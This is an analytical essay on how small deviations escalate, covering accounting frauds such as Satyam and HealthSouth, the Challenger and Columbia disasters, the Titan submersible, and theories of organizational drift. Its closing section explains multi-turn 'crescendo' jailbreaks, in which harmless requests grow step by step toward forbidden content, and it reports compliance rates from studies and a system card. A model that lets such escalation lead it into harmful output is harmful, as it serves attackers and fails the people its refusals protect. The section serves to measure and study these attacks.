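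In his letter, Raju gave another reason the gap grew, which the worked example leaves out. Satyam had to carry extra staff and assets to make its inflated size believable, which raised costs and reduced true profit. Raju's last attempt to close the gap was to have Satyam buy two companies linked to his family, which would have replaced fictitious assets with real ones. Shareholders objected, and the deal collapsed.

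The SEC's 2011 complaint describes more than 6,000 fake invoices and dates the fraud to at least 2003. The evidence that it began with a marginal gap comes mainly from Raju, who had reason to present himself as trapped. He also wrote that he had not profited, but India's securities regulator later ordered him and others to give up gains from selling shares. Satyam would probably count as a fraud under Schrand and Zechman's criteria even if Raju's account of its beginning is true, because executives who start small can still enrich themselves.

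Schrand and Zechman cite HealthSouth, an American chain of rehabilitation hospitals, as an example of fraud. According to the SEC's 2003 complaint, HealthSouth's chief executive, Richard Scrushy, told staff to inflate profits soon after the company's shares began trading in 1986. Each quarter, senior officers compared actual results with analysts' forecasts. If profits fell short, accounting staff met to decide which false entries would make up the difference. They knew the auditors ignored additions to a hospital's assets below a certain amount, so they kept many of the entries small.

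On this account, the deception was deliberate from the start, because the staff knew the true figure before they wrote the false one. The SEC's figures imply that HealthSouth overstated its profit before tax by about $421 million in 1999, $365 million in 2000 and $425 million in 2001. The overstatement did not grow steadily in those years, although it may have grown earlier. All five of the company's former finance chiefs pleaded guilty. A jury acquitted Scrushy of criminal charges in 2005, but a judge in a civil case later held him responsible for the fraud.

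Former executives tend to describe their own cases as more like Satyam than HealthSouth. Suh, Sweeney and colleagues (2018), in *Boiling the Frog Slowly*, interviewed 13 former finance executives convicted of accounting fraud. Most described small steps, and some couldn't say when they had first done something wrong. Three still denied wrongdoing. The interviews show in detail how fraud felt to those involved, but all 13 had volunteered and had years to settle on an explanation, and a gradual slide is a more comfortable explanation than a decision to steal.

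### Learning that nobody is checking

Cheynel, Cianciaruso and Zhou (2023), in *Fraud Power Laws*, offer another explanation for growing misstatements. In their mathematical model, a manager who commits fraud doesn't know how good the company's monitoring is. Each year the fraud goes undetected, the manager thinks weak monitoring is more likely and commits a larger fraud.

A simple example shows how quickly a manager's perceived risk of getting caught can fall. Suppose the manager initially thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the auditor is competent. A competent auditor has a 50 percent chance of catching the fraud in any year, and an incompetent one never catches it. The manager therefore starts with a perceived risk of 25 percent. After one year without detection, the perceived chance that the auditor is competent falls to a third, and the perceived risk for the next year falls to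 17 percent. After three years without detection, the risk is below 6 percent.

Cheynel and colleagues find that extremely large frauds are more common in data on real misstatements than a bell-shaped distribution would predict, which is consistent with their model. They also report evidence that the frauds grow steeply and that managers learn from not being caught. Such learning could also explain some of the cheating in the experiments with rising pay.

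If fraud grows because managers learn that they can escape detection, a change of auditor should reduce new fraud by making them less certain of escaping it again. But fraud may also grow because profit reported early leaves a shortfall in the following year. A manager who feels unable to confess may then have to keep increasing the overstatement to cover that shortfall, even under a new auditor.

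Managers who weigh these risks may misreport without their conscience first becoming numb. *A Survey of Restatement Literature* (Sievers and Sofilkanitsch, 2025) organizes the research on misreporting around the same weighing of costs and benefits, while allowing for managers' personal characteristics.

### A minor breach before a false estimate

Researchers can't use company records to separate these explanations from a change in people's standards, but in an experiment they can control what people do first. In *Why Financial Executives Do Bad Things*, Rose, Rose and colleagues (2020) asked 65 practicing Dutch controllers, who oversee company accounts, and 69 American executive MBA students to imagine running the accounts of a large division.

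Participants decided whether to give employees leftover company mugs or polo shirts, against a rule that reserved such items for marketing. They also estimated the expected cost of repairs under warranty. The division had a profit of $42 million before this cost and a target of $40.5 million, so it would meet the target only if the estimate was $1.5 million or less. Half of the participants made the gift decision first, and the other half made the warranty decision first. The chief financial officer was either kind and relaxed about targets or unkind and aggressive about them.

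To avoid making participants confess to misreporting, Rose and colleagues asked what other controllers would do about the warranty. Answers ranged from −3 (most would record $1.5 million or less) to +3 (most would record $2 million or more), so lower scores mean more expected misreporting. The analysis included only the 94 participants who chose to break the gift rule:

| Chief financial officer | Warranty decision first | Gift decision first |
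|---|---|---|
| Kind and relaxed | −0.78 | −1.11 |
| Unkind and aggressive | −0.92 | 0.67 |

Breaking the gift rule first made no significant difference to expected misreporting under the kind officer (p = 0.42), but it was followed by less expected misreporting under the unkind officer (p = 0.002), the opposite of what the slippery-slope claim predicts. Rose and colleagues suggest that an unpleasant boss made people more alert to the harm after they had broken a rule.

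They also conclude that a kind boss encourages misreporting. The table supports this only for participants who had decided about the gifts first. Among those who started with the warranty, the boss's manner made almost no difference.

Leaving out the people who kept the gift rule creates a more serious problem. The analysis includes 52 people who made the warranty decision first and 42 who made the gift decision first. If each order began with 67 people, about 78 percent of the warranty-first group broke the gift rule, compared with 63 percent of the gift-first group. The order may therefore have affected who broke the rule, in which case the remaining groups were no longer comparable. An analysis of all 134 participants would avoid this problem.

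The small wrong also differed in kind from the large one. Rose and colleagues chose an unrelated rule because even minor misreporting would violate a controller's professional standards. The experiment therefore tests whether breaking any rule weakens respect for rules in general. It doesn't test the progression the fraud cases suggest, from a slightly false estimate to a very false one.

In a second experiment, senior auditors from two large accounting firms read about a controller who had recorded the $1.5 million estimate. On a scale from 0 to 7, they rated the risk of fraud at 5.2 when the financial officer was unkind and 4.0 when the officer was kind. Whether the controller had given away the gifts hardly affected their ratings (4.7 compared with 4.6). The article reports 78 auditors in one place and 82 in another, but the effect of the officer's manner is large enough that the discrepancy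 shouldn't matter.

Rose and colleagues see a mismatch between what worries auditors and what leads executives to misreport. But the auditors may have been right to ignore the gifts, since breaking the rule on gifts did not increase expected misreporting in the first experiment.

### The companies missing from the record

Enforcement cases come only from frauds that someone discovered. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?*, estimate that about one corporate fraud in three comes to light, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 24 to 45 percent. They compared how often fraud emerged at other companies and at former clients of Arthur Andersen, the auditor that collapsed after the Enron scandal. Andersen's clients had to find new auditors, so they probably received closer scrutiny.

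If frauds that grow are more likely to be discovered, the known cases can make growth look more typical than it is. Suppose that 150 frauds grow and 150 stay small, and that investigators find half of the growing ones but only 16 percent of the small ones. They find 99 frauds, about a third of the total, and 75 of those are growing. A researcher who studied only those 99 would conclude that about three-quarters of frauds escalate, when only half do.

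Companies whose optimism proved justified are also missing from the investigated cases. In the worked example, if true profit had reached 126 in year 3, the managers could have replaced the borrowed 5, reported 121 and never overstated anything again. Nobody would have investigated them. Without knowing how many companies do this, we can't estimate how often a small overstatement leads to a large one.

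*Prevention is Better than Cure* (2024) reduces this problem by looking for warning signs before anyone knows which companies will misreport. It uses Benford's law, which describes how often each digit comes first in many naturally occurring sets of numbers. About 30 percent of these numbers begin with 1, and fewer than 5 percent with 9. Managers' adjustments, honest or not, tend to disturb this pattern. The forecasting model flags companies whose quarterly accounts increasingly depart from it.

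In a test on companies not used to build it, the model flagged 91 percent of those that misreported a year later and 30 percent of those that didn't misreport. Only 36 percent of flagged companies went on to misreport, but the published rates imply that 2 or 3 percent of unflagged ones did. Increasing irregularity therefore seems to be a warning sign. The test doesn't show that earlier adjustments cause later misreporting, because a struggling business could lead managers to do both. Some of the apparent false alarms may also be undetected frauds.

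Among ordinary companies, a larger share of the model's alarms would be false. The rates imply that about 16 percent of the companies in the test misreported. The US audit regulator PCAOB reports in *Data Points* (2025) that corrections serious enough to make a company reissue past accounts occurred at a rate of about 3 percent a year from 2005 to 2024. If only 3 percent of companies were about to misreport, and the model's error rates stayed the same, about one in twelve flagged companies would go on to misreport.

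The PCAOB also found that just under 30 percent of these corrections followed a change of auditor in the previous year, while only 11 percent of all companies change auditors in a year. New auditors may notice what their predecessors had gradually come to accept. But they may also find errors because they recheck old balances, and companies with accounting problems may be more likely to lose their auditors.

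## Challenger and the normalization of deviance

A group can also come to accept a growing problem without anyone lying about it or profiting from it. The best-known example is the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its two booster rockets. Engineers had been finding heat damage in booster joints since 1981, but NASA and Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, kept deciding the shuttle was safe to fly.

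The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, led by former Attorney General William Rogers, investigated that year and blamed a flawed decision process. Diane Vaughan then spent almost a decade studying the same records. In her 1996 book, *The Challenger Launch Decision*, she argued that the people involved had mostly followed NASA's rules and sincerely believed the joints were safe.

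### How the joints worked

Each booster was a stack of steel cases filled with solid fuel. Where two cases met, a rim on one fitted into a groove on the other. Two rubber O-rings, each about a quarter of an inch thick, sealed the gap, and putty shielded them from the burning fuel. Thiokol expected the pressure at ignition to push on the putty, compress the air behind it and drive the primary O-ring into the gap. The secondary O-ring was a backup in case the primary leaked.

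Thiokol had calculated that pressure would tighten the joint, but in a 1977 test the metal bent the other way and the gap opened by as much as 0.052 inches, which could keep the secondary ring from gripping the metal. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, recommended a redesign. He also wrote memos in 1978 and 1979 for his superior to sign. In the first, he warned of "catastrophic failure". Thiokol disputed the measurements, and NASA kept the basic design but added thicker shims and larger O-rings.

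NASA at first listed the joint among the parts that had a backup. After further tests, Marshall concluded in 1982 that the secondary ring might not seal once the joint had opened, and it changed the listing that December. NASA's rules required a backup, so officials approved an exception in March 1983, less than a week before the next launch. Several managers later testified that they had still expected the secondary ring to work unless a joint's parts fitted together unusually badly.

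### Damage from 1981 to 1985

On the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, hot gas ate 0.053 inches into a primary ring. This remained the deepest erosion in any field joint, the kind that workers assembled at the launch site. But damage became more frequent, and it took new forms:

| Flight | Ring temperature | What engineers found | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | 70°F | Erosion of a primary ring in a field joint | The next flight's readiness review did not cover it |
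| February 1984 | 57°F | Erosion in a field joint and in a nozzle joint, at the base of the booster | NASA accepted the possibility of further erosion |
| January 1985 | 53°F | Soot behind the primary rings of two field joints, and heat damage to a secondary ring | Thiokol called the condition undesirable but acceptable |
| April 1985 | 75°F | A nozzle joint's primary ring that never sealed, and erosion of its secondary ring | Marshall imposed a launch constraint, then waived it for every flight |
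| October 1985 | 75°F | Soot behind the primary rings of two field joints | The next flight's top-level review did not cover it |

After the February 1984 flight, Thiokol calculated that a jet of gas could erode a ring by at most 0.090 inches. In a laboratory test, a ring with 0.095 inches cut away had still held the pressure. The margin was only about 5 percent, but it became the justification for flying. Later tests raised the tolerable loss to 0.125 inches.

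The calculation applied only to a ring that had already sealed when the gas reached it. Soot behind a ring was a different warning, because it meant gas had got past the ring before it sealed. Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who worked on the seals, described this to the Commission as a race between erosion and sealing. After the January 1985 launch, the coldest until then, he found the grease between two O-rings "blackened just like coal".

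In April 1985, the primary ring in a nozzle joint failed to seal in time and eroded by 0.171 inches, almost twice the supposed maximum. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, imposed a launch constraint, a formal status for problems that could justify stopping a flight. He also accepted the explanation that a leak check had missed a bad seal. Before each launch, workers pumped air between the two O-rings to check for leaks, but if the pressure was too low, putty could make a bad primary seal look sound. Raising the pressure from 100 to 200 pounds per square inch would therefore expose a bad ring. Mulloy waived the constraint for the next six flights and for Challenger.

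But the air used in the leak check also blew holes in the putty, which later focused hot gas onto the ring and eroded it. Engineers at Marshall and Thiokol knew this. As the check pressure for nozzle joints rose from 50 to 100 and then 200 pounds per square inch, the share of flights with damage in those joints rose from 12 to 56 and then 88 percent. NASA accepted more erosion in exchange for greater confidence that each ring was in place.

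In August 1985, Thiokol and Marshall briefed NASA headquarters on the whole seal problem. They wrote that the lack of a good secondary seal in the field joints was "most critical", but concluded that the shuttle was safe to fly. Thiokol set up a team to find a solution, but its members complained of delays, including in an October memo that began with the word "HELP!"

### The night before the launch

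On January 27, 1986, forecasters expected the temperature at the launch site to fall to about 22°F overnight and reach only 26°F by launch time. Thiokol's engineers in Utah feared that the cold would make the rubber O-rings too stiff to follow the metal as the joint opened. In a laboratory test the year before, a ring at 75°F had lost contact with the metal for 2.4 seconds, and one at 50°F had not regained it after ten minutes. In flight, the secondary ring had a good chance of sealing only within the first 0.17 seconds after ignition.

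The engineers presented their case by telephone that evening to managers at Marshall and at the launch site. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, recommended against launching with the O-rings below 53°F, the coldest they had been on any previous flight.

Mulloy disagreed. Two tests at 30°F had suggested that a ring would seal before the joint opened, although neither used a real joint. Someone else on the call pointed out that soot had also got past rings at 75°F. Boisjoly replied that there had been much more soot at 53°F, but he couldn't quantify his concern when the others asked him to. George Hardy, a senior Marshall engineer, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch over Thiokol's objection.

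Thiokol's group then left the call for half an hour to talk privately. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson kept arguing against the launch. Jerald Mason, the senior executive present, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, made the final decision, and Thiokol returned to the call to recommend a launch. Nobody told the two top launch officials about the disagreement.

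Lund later testified that Thiokol normally had to prove to Marshall that the boosters were ready, but that night he and his colleagues had tried to prove that the boosters would fail. The available data could not support either conclusion about a launch at such a low temperature, so the burden of proof largely decided the outcome.

### What the undamaged flights would have shown

The managers compared the temperatures of flights on which the field joints had suffered heat damage. There were seven, at 53, 57, 58, 63, 70, 70 and 75°F. With four cold flights and three warm ones, the list gives little sign that cold matters. But warm flights were much more common, and most had no damage at all:

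| Ring temperature | Flights with recovered boosters | Flights with field-joint damage |
|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 |
| 66°F or above | 19 | 3 |

If temperature made no difference, there would be about a 0.4 percent chance that the four coldest flights were all among the seven with damage. This figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because the cutoff for the coldest flights was chosen from the same data.

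The relationship with temperature remains if we count only the 15 flights after NASA raised the leak-check pressure for field joints to 200 pounds. All four cold flights came after that change, so the higher pressure could also have produced the pattern seen across all flights. Among the 15, damage occurred on all four cold flights and on two of the 11 warm ones. If temperature made no difference, the chance of such a split would be about 1 percent.

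The pattern was still easy to miss. If we also count nozzle joints, ten of the 19 warm flights had damage, and the difference between warm and cold flights could plausibly be due to chance. But the relevant comparison was limited to field joints, because the joint that failed on Challenger was a field joint.

In 1989, the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley used data from earlier shuttle flights to estimate the risk at Challenger's O-ring temperature of 31°F. They put the chance of a catastrophic field-joint failure at 13 percent or more, compared with about 2 percent at 60°F. Any such estimate depends on extending a trend to 22 degrees below the coldest earlier flight. An engineer could have used these figures to answer the demand for a number, though they would not have proved that the joint would fail.

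### Vaughan's explanation

Vaughan began her research expecting to find misconduct. As Vaughan (2004) recalls in *Theorizing disaster*, she changed her mind after checking three supposed rule violations and finding that each action had followed NASA's procedures. She then reconstructed the decisions about the boosters in order, using more than 122,000 pages of documents, and found a repeated sequence:

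1. Engineers find damage that they did not expect.
2. They formally record it as a possible danger.
3. They analyze the cause and test how much damage the part can stand.
4. Managers and engineers agree that the remaining risk is acceptable.
5. The shuttle flies and returns, and the decision becomes a precedent.

The next review then starts from the last accepted condition instead of the original design, which allowed no erosion. For example, in February 1985, a detailed analysis of the recent cold flight had shrunk to a single page by the time it reached NASA's top-level review. That page justified the risk partly by citing the March 1984 review, and left out temperature.

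This resembles Gino and Bazerman's induction mechanism, in which each accepted step becomes the standard for the next. But NASA's engineers measured the damage, ran tests and argued about the results; they didn't simply stop noticing it. Vaughan argues that this analysis made the damage seem normal, because it gave the engineers reason to think they understood each new case.

She offers three explanations for why this went on so long. In the reviews, engineers and managers built up a shared belief that the joints were safe. Budget cuts and a crowded schedule made it normal to trade some safety for speed and lower cost, so that a redesign needed stronger evidence than another flight did. Information also became simpler as it moved upward, from thick packets of charts and a day of argument at the lowest level to two pages and ten minutes at the top.

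Vaughan also argues that the Commission misunderstood NASA's language. A NASA waiver was a signed document recording an exception after an extra review. It did not mean that a manager had ignored a rule. "Acceptable risk" appeared in the safety charts for other shuttle parts because NASA assumed that some danger would remain in any experimental vehicle. More than 700 parts were in the same risk category as the boosters.

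Other parts of her correction are less convincing. Vaughan writes that the Commission misreported Ray's 1977 memo as calling the design unacceptable, when he had written that making no change to it was unacceptable. But the Commission's chapter on the history of the joint describes the memo just as she does. She also interprets the word "catastrophe" in Boisjoly's written warning of July 1985 as the standard term for a type of failure. But he wrote too of his "honest and very real fear" of losing a flight, which is hard to read as routine language.

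NASA required managers to report launch constraints to the shuttle program's central office, and the Commission found that Marshall had not done so. Vaughan is right that a waiver was not in itself a violation, but this doesn't answer the finding, because the officials who should have known about these waivers did not.

The damage also did not grow steadily. The deepest erosion in a field joint came on the second flight, before anyone had grown used to it. Later damage was worse in other ways. It was more frequent, and gas sometimes got past the primary ring. NASA therefore had to accept several kinds of warning, and its calculated limit for erosion covered only one of them.

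### The Commission, Boisjoly and Feynman

The Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed their recommendation at Marshall's urging, against their own engineers' views, "to accommodate a major customer". It also blamed Marshall managers for trying to solve serious problems among themselves instead of reporting them. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, the Commission thought managers knew, or should have known, that the joints were dangerous.

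Boisjoly's testimony supports much of this. He said that no engineer had spoken in favor of launching and that the managers had stopped listening. He later objected to Vaughan's book, telling her, "You make us sound like puppets." Her explanation relies so heavily on culture and organization that it leaves little room for the difference between someone who protested and someone who overruled him.

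Vaughan replies that hindsight shaped the Commission's choice of witnesses. Of the 15 working engineers on the call, it heard testimony from the seven who opposed the launch and from none who supported it. She also points out that Boisjoly had earlier accepted the joints as safe enough to fly. He testified that he was comfortable with flights in conditions NASA had experienced before, but he objected to going far outside them.

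That distinction makes the final night a poor example of gradual acceptance. The ring temperature fell from a previous low of 53°F to 31°F in a single step. Engineers who had accepted soot and erosion for more than a year noticed the drop at once and tried to stop the launch. We would expect this if people react to the size of the latest step, but the engineers also had new test results on cold rubber, which could explain their reaction instead. The managers who overruled them accepted a large change, which the slippery-slope claim does not explain.

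Vaughan believes that the same three influences also produced the final decision. The gradual acceptance of damage probably made that decision easier, because both sides discussed how much more damage the joint could stand, and nobody proposed returning to the original standard of no damage. But it doesn't explain why the managers set aside a recommendation from their own engineering department. Customer pressure and the reversed burden of proof explain that more directly.

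The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, compared the earlier flights to "a kind of Russian roulette", in which each success made the next risk seem smaller. Vaughan rejects the comparison because the engineers did not think they were gambling. But Feynman's argument doesn't require anyone to have felt reckless, since people can become overconfident after a run of successes without realizing that they are gambling.

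In an appendix to the official report, Feynman wrote that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100, among working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among managers. The shuttle had returned safely from all 24 flights before the Challenger accident. The chance of 24 successes in a row would be 79 percent if the risk on each flight were 1 in 100, and almost 100 percent if it were 1 in 100,000. The perfect record was therefore hardly any reason to prefer the managers' estimate.

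Feynman also objected to describing the damage in terms of a safety margin. Mulloy told the Commission that O-rings could lose 0.125 inches and still seal, more than twice the 0.053 inches they had lost in a field joint. But a safety margin normally means that a part would stay undamaged even under more strain than it will meet. The designers had not intended the O-rings to erode at all, so the erosion was evidence that they did not understand how the joint worked.

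### Columbia

On February 1, 2003, the shuttle Columbia broke apart on its way back to Earth, again killing a crew of seven. Foam from the external fuel tank had knocked a hole in the left wing during launch, and hot gas entered through it during reentry. Foam had been coming loose for years. A few days after the accident, the shuttle program's manager, Ron Dittemore, held up a piece of foam and said, "We were comfortable with it."

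In *System Effects*, Vaughan compares the two accidents. Flights with foam damage often came before flights with little or none, so engineers thought they had solved the problem. When damage kept recurring, they came to see it as normal for the shuttle. Each safe return strengthened the belief that foam was a maintenance issue and not a threat to the crew.

After Challenger, NASA replaced or reassigned managers, tracked problems over time and brought astronauts into launch decisions. But the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the safety offices at NASA's centers still depended on money from the programs they oversaw. Budget cuts later undid some of the other reforms. If the same kind of drift can recur 17 years later under different managers, replacing the people involved is probably not enough to prevent it.

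The Columbia inquiry is weaker confirmation of Vaughan's theory than an independent inquiry would be, because Vaughan testified before the board, joined its staff and wrote a chapter of its report, as she describes in *NASA Revisited*. Her knowledge of Challenger may have helped the investigators recognize a real pattern, but it may also have influenced which similarities they looked for.

The board's diagnosis was also hard to act on. The board named NASA's culture as a primary cause, but an article published by NASA (2013) points out that "culture" can cover almost everything people at an organization know, believe and do. A manager can raise the temperature limit for a launch or give a safety office its own budget, but it is less clear how to change a culture or tell whether it has changed.

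A better test would examine the warnings that NASA did not accept. According to Vaughan, NASA always stopped flying to fix problems that plainly threatened the vehicle, such as a cracked fuel duct in a main engine, but kept flying with ambiguous problems that the shuttle seemed to tolerate. This suggests that acceptance depends on how clear the danger is, not just on how gradually it grows.

### The Titan submersible

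The US Coast Guard's 2025 report on the Titan submersible can serve as a test of Vaughan's idea, and she had no direct connection with it. Titan imploded in June 2023 on its way to the wreck of the Titanic, killing all five people aboard. Its hull was made largely of carbon fiber, an unusual material for a passenger vessel diving that deep.

At the end of a dive in July 2022, people aboard Titan heard a loud bang. On later dives, the hull's sensors recorded a change in how it responded to pressure. The Coast Guard concluded that OceanGate, Titan's operator, had failed to investigate the problem properly and should have stopped using the hull. As at NASA, a part had shown an unexpected sign of trouble and then survived further use.

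In other respects, the case fits Vaughan's account poorly. NASA's engineers recorded the damage, reviewed it through an elaborate official process and gradually agreed to accept it. OceanGate avoided independent certification, and the investigators found that its managers had used the threat of dismissal to discourage employees from raising safety concerns. Stockton Rush, the chief executive, died on the dive and may have sincerely believed that the vessel was safe, but he had the authority to override objections, so the company could dive without its specialists' agreement.

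Calling both the Challenger and OceanGate disasters normalization of deviance would hide a difference between them. At NASA, a better analysis or a more independent review might have changed people's minds. At OceanGate, critics had already raised many of the main concerns, but their warnings had little effect because the person they criticized controlled the company.

### Other theories of drift

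Vaughan's explanation for why organizations move toward danger is one of several. In 1997, the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen described work as bounded by three limits, beyond which an organization loses too much money, the work takes too much effort, or an accident happens. Managers push for lower costs, and workers look for easier ways to do their jobs. Both pressures can move everyday practice toward the accident limit without anyone deciding to accept more risk. That limit is usually harder to see than the other two.

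The organizational researcher Scott Snook proposed "practical drift" in *Friendly Fire* (2000), a study of how two American fighter jets shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994, killing 26 people. Different units had adapted the official procedures to their own daily work. Each adaptation made sense locally and caused no trouble while the units operated separately. The adaptations became dangerous when the units had to coordinate, because each assumed the others were following the written rules.

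The three theories predict different kinds of evidence. If Snook is right, investigators should find a widening gap between the written rules and what people do. At NASA, Vaughan found that official documents came to permit the damage, so practice and paperwork changed together. Rasmussen's theory predicts that practice will move toward the boundary whenever cost or workload pressure increases, even when there is no warning sign to reinterpret.

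Later writers have blurred these differences. *Reduction of Normalization of Deviation* (Xu et al., 2024) defines the process as departures from correct practice becoming the accepted norm. This definition would cover a mechanic who skips an inspection, and it fits Snook's military units well. It fits NASA only if "correct practice" means the original design standard, because many of the engineers were following the procedures in force at the time.

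A good safety record is also not always a reliable sign that an organization has stayed away from the boundary. Dekker and Pitzer (2015), in *Examining the asymptote in safety progress*, note that large fatal accidents sometimes occur unexpectedly in industries whose figures for minor injuries and incidents have stopped improving. Counts of minor injuries may be of little use in predicting a rare disaster with a different cause; a low rate of falls at a rocket factory, for example, would not show whether an O-ring will seal.

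In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (2025), the security researcher Johann Rehberger also applies the idea to companies that give AI agents more access and less supervision because earlier uses caused no obvious harm. He argues that they mistake the absence of a successful attack for evidence of security. The reasoning he describes resembles the inference from 24 safe shuttle flights, but his essay is a warning, not a study of how particular companies made their decisions.

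### What accident histories leave out

Like the fraud records, accident histories leave out the cases that ended well. Investigators start with the part that failed and work back to the warnings that were accepted. They rarely examine accepted warnings that turned out to be harmless.

NASA must have accepted many problems during the shuttle program, since engineers found unexpected problems on many parts after every mission and the program flew for 30 years. Two of the accepted problems each destroyed a shuttle. Without knowing how many others NASA accepted, how large those risks were, and how often accepting them was the right decision, we can't calculate how much more dangerous it is to accept a problem gradually.

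Some researchers have looked for evidence beyond Challenger. Vaughan (2024) describes her later study of air traffic control as a "negative case", because that system mostly gets things right. *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance* (Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues, 2023) brought together research from several high-risk industries. But researchers at the University of Aberdeen still see a lack of comprehensive work on how and why people in the energy industry come to accept deviance.

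A stronger study would select a large set of unexpected problems before anyone knew how they would end. Researchers could record how quickly each problem grew, how serious independent experts judged it to be and whether the organization kept operating. It would support the slippery-slope claim if organizations tolerated problems that grew in small steps more often than equally severe problems that grew quickly. The experts would have to judge each problem without knowing its history, because they might also get used to a problem that grew gradually.

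Challenger by itself provides no such comparison, because we don't know whether NASA would have stopped flying if the damage of 1985 had appeared on the first flight. Milton Silveira, NASA's chief engineer, said after the accident that he would have insisted on a redesign in 1982 if he had known that the joint had no reliable backup. His statement suggests that someone who had not followed each step might have reacted more strongly, but he made it with hindsight.

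The case is also only loosely related to dishonesty. The students who overclaimed on math problems knew they had not solved them, and the staff at HealthSouth knew their entries were false. Most of the people who approved shuttle flights seem to have believed what they signed. They could have been negligent without being dishonest, and a mistaken judgment about an O-ring isn't evidence that small lies make larger ones easier.

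This difference affects what might prevent the behavior. In *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, Vaughan argues that the threat of punishment does little when people regard their actions as normal. An engineer who believes that a damaged seal is safe has no reason to think the threat applies. Punishment could still make that engineer check more carefully, but could also make colleagues less willing to report the damage.

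## Language models and requests that escalate over a conversation

Researchers can compare gradual and sudden escalation in experiments on language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests. A tester can make such a request immediately or lead up to it over several turns, and count how often the model complies in each case. The same comparison is impossible for the shuttle program, because nobody can rerun it with all the O-ring damage appearing on a single flight.

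In a crescendo-style attack, the user starts with a harmless request and asks for slightly more at each turn, working toward something the model would refuse if asked directly. The name comes from *Great, Now Write an Article About That*, by Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024), who compared the method to the foot-in-the-door technique. Working by hand, they got every chatbot they tested to carry out nearly all of their forbidden tasks. But they had up to four attempts at each task and could retry after a refusal. If a single attempt works 30 percent of the time, at least one of four will work 76 percent of the time. Their result therefore shows that the method can succeed, but not how much more often models comply after a gradual lead-up than after a direct request.

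### The missing condition

To estimate Δ for a model, a tester needs to make the same final request at once and after a gradual lead-up. A third condition, in which the request follows equally many unrelated turns, is also necessary, because a long conversation might weaken a model's refusals whatever it is about. If *F* means that the model fulfills the final request, the difference splits into two parts:

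Δ = [P(*F* | gradual) − P(*F* | unrelated turns)] + [P(*F* | unrelated turns) − P(*F* | at once)]

Suppose a model complies with 10 percent of requests made with no lead-up, 25 percent made after unrelated turns, and 60 percent made after a gradual lead-up. Δ, the total increase in compliance, is then 0.50. The length of the conversation accounts for 0.15 of this and its content for 0.35. Some of that 0.35 could come from staying on one topic rather than from escalation, so a better test would add a lead-up on the same topic that never becomes more harmful.

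The final request also has to make sense by itself. If it refers back to earlier turns, a model that sees it alone may fail to comply only because it can't tell what the request means.

None of the studies described here has all three conditions in one experiment. Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, come closest, with two experiments that each supply part of the comparison. In one, they made the same harmful requests at once, repeatedly with minor rewording, or after a conversation that began with safe, related topics:

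| Model | At once | Repeated | After a gradual lead-up | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 34% | 37% | 96% | 0.62 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 43% | 45% | 82% | 0.39 |
| GPT-4o | 12% | 18% | 71% | 0.59 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5% | 9% | 44% | 0.39 |

Repeating the request raised compliance by only 2 to 6 percentage points, so having more chances to comply explains little of the effect. But the models had usually refused the request already, and those refusals stayed in the conversation, so repetition is a poor substitute for unrelated turns, which would contain no refusals.

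The other experiment, by Li and colleagues, kept the number of turns equal. Before making the final request, they asked seven models a series of questions from a dataset with harmfulness ratings. The questions rose in harmfulness, came in mixed order, or were only mild ones repeated throughout. On average, the models complied with the final request 89 percent of the time after the rising series, 77 percent after the repeated mild questions and 60 percent after the mixed series.

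The averages don't show how much the models differed. Llama 3 complied with 82 percent of requests after the rising series and 46 percent after the mild one. If each rate comes from 50 requests, as the rounding suggests, the 95 percent confidence interval for this difference runs from about 19 to 53 percentage points. Two versions of an older model, Vicuna, complied just as often after the mild series as after the rising one. They also account for about 70 percent of the average difference between the rising series and the mixed one, which led to less compliance.

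The experiment gives some evidence that escalation matters beyond the length of the conversation, at least for some models. It can't show how much length matters by itself, because it reports no rate for the same requests made without any earlier conversation. The mild questions may also have had their own effect, since they came from a collection of more and less malicious questions, not from everyday conversation.

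In *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction* (2026), researchers kept the final request fixed and changed the earlier turns. Compliance fell when they shuffled those turns, removed some of them or inserted a refusal. This is good evidence that the earlier conversation affects the answer, but weaker evidence that gradual escalation in particular does. The conversations came from a method designed to get the model to comply, and almost any disruption might have made them less effective.

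### Current models

More recent models still do worse in conversations than on single requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, gives results for five of the company's models. In the conversations, another Claude model plays a user who gradually tries to steer the model toward a harmful outcome. The child safety results show the gap most clearly:

| Model | Safe replies to single harmful requests, no system prompt | Conversations handled appropriately, no system prompt | Conversations handled appropriately, claude.ai |
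|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 99.9% | 84% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 86% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 99.95% | 88% | 96% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 100% | 88% | 98% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 100% | 89% | Not offered |

A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a company places before the conversation. The gap nearly disappears with the system prompt Anthropic uses on its consumer site, claude.ai. Simple instructions can therefore greatly change a model's tendency to give way over a conversation. Anthropic ran all these tests without the additional safeguards it applies in production.

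The gap isn't an estimate of Δ, because the requests in the conversations differ from the single requests. A conversation also fails if any one reply is inappropriate, so the model has more chances to fail, but this explains little of the gap. If Fable 5.1 failed on 0.1 percent of replies independently, about 1 percent of ten-reply conversations would fail, compared with the 16 percent that did. However, the conversations may contain more ambiguous requests, which are harder to handle at any point.

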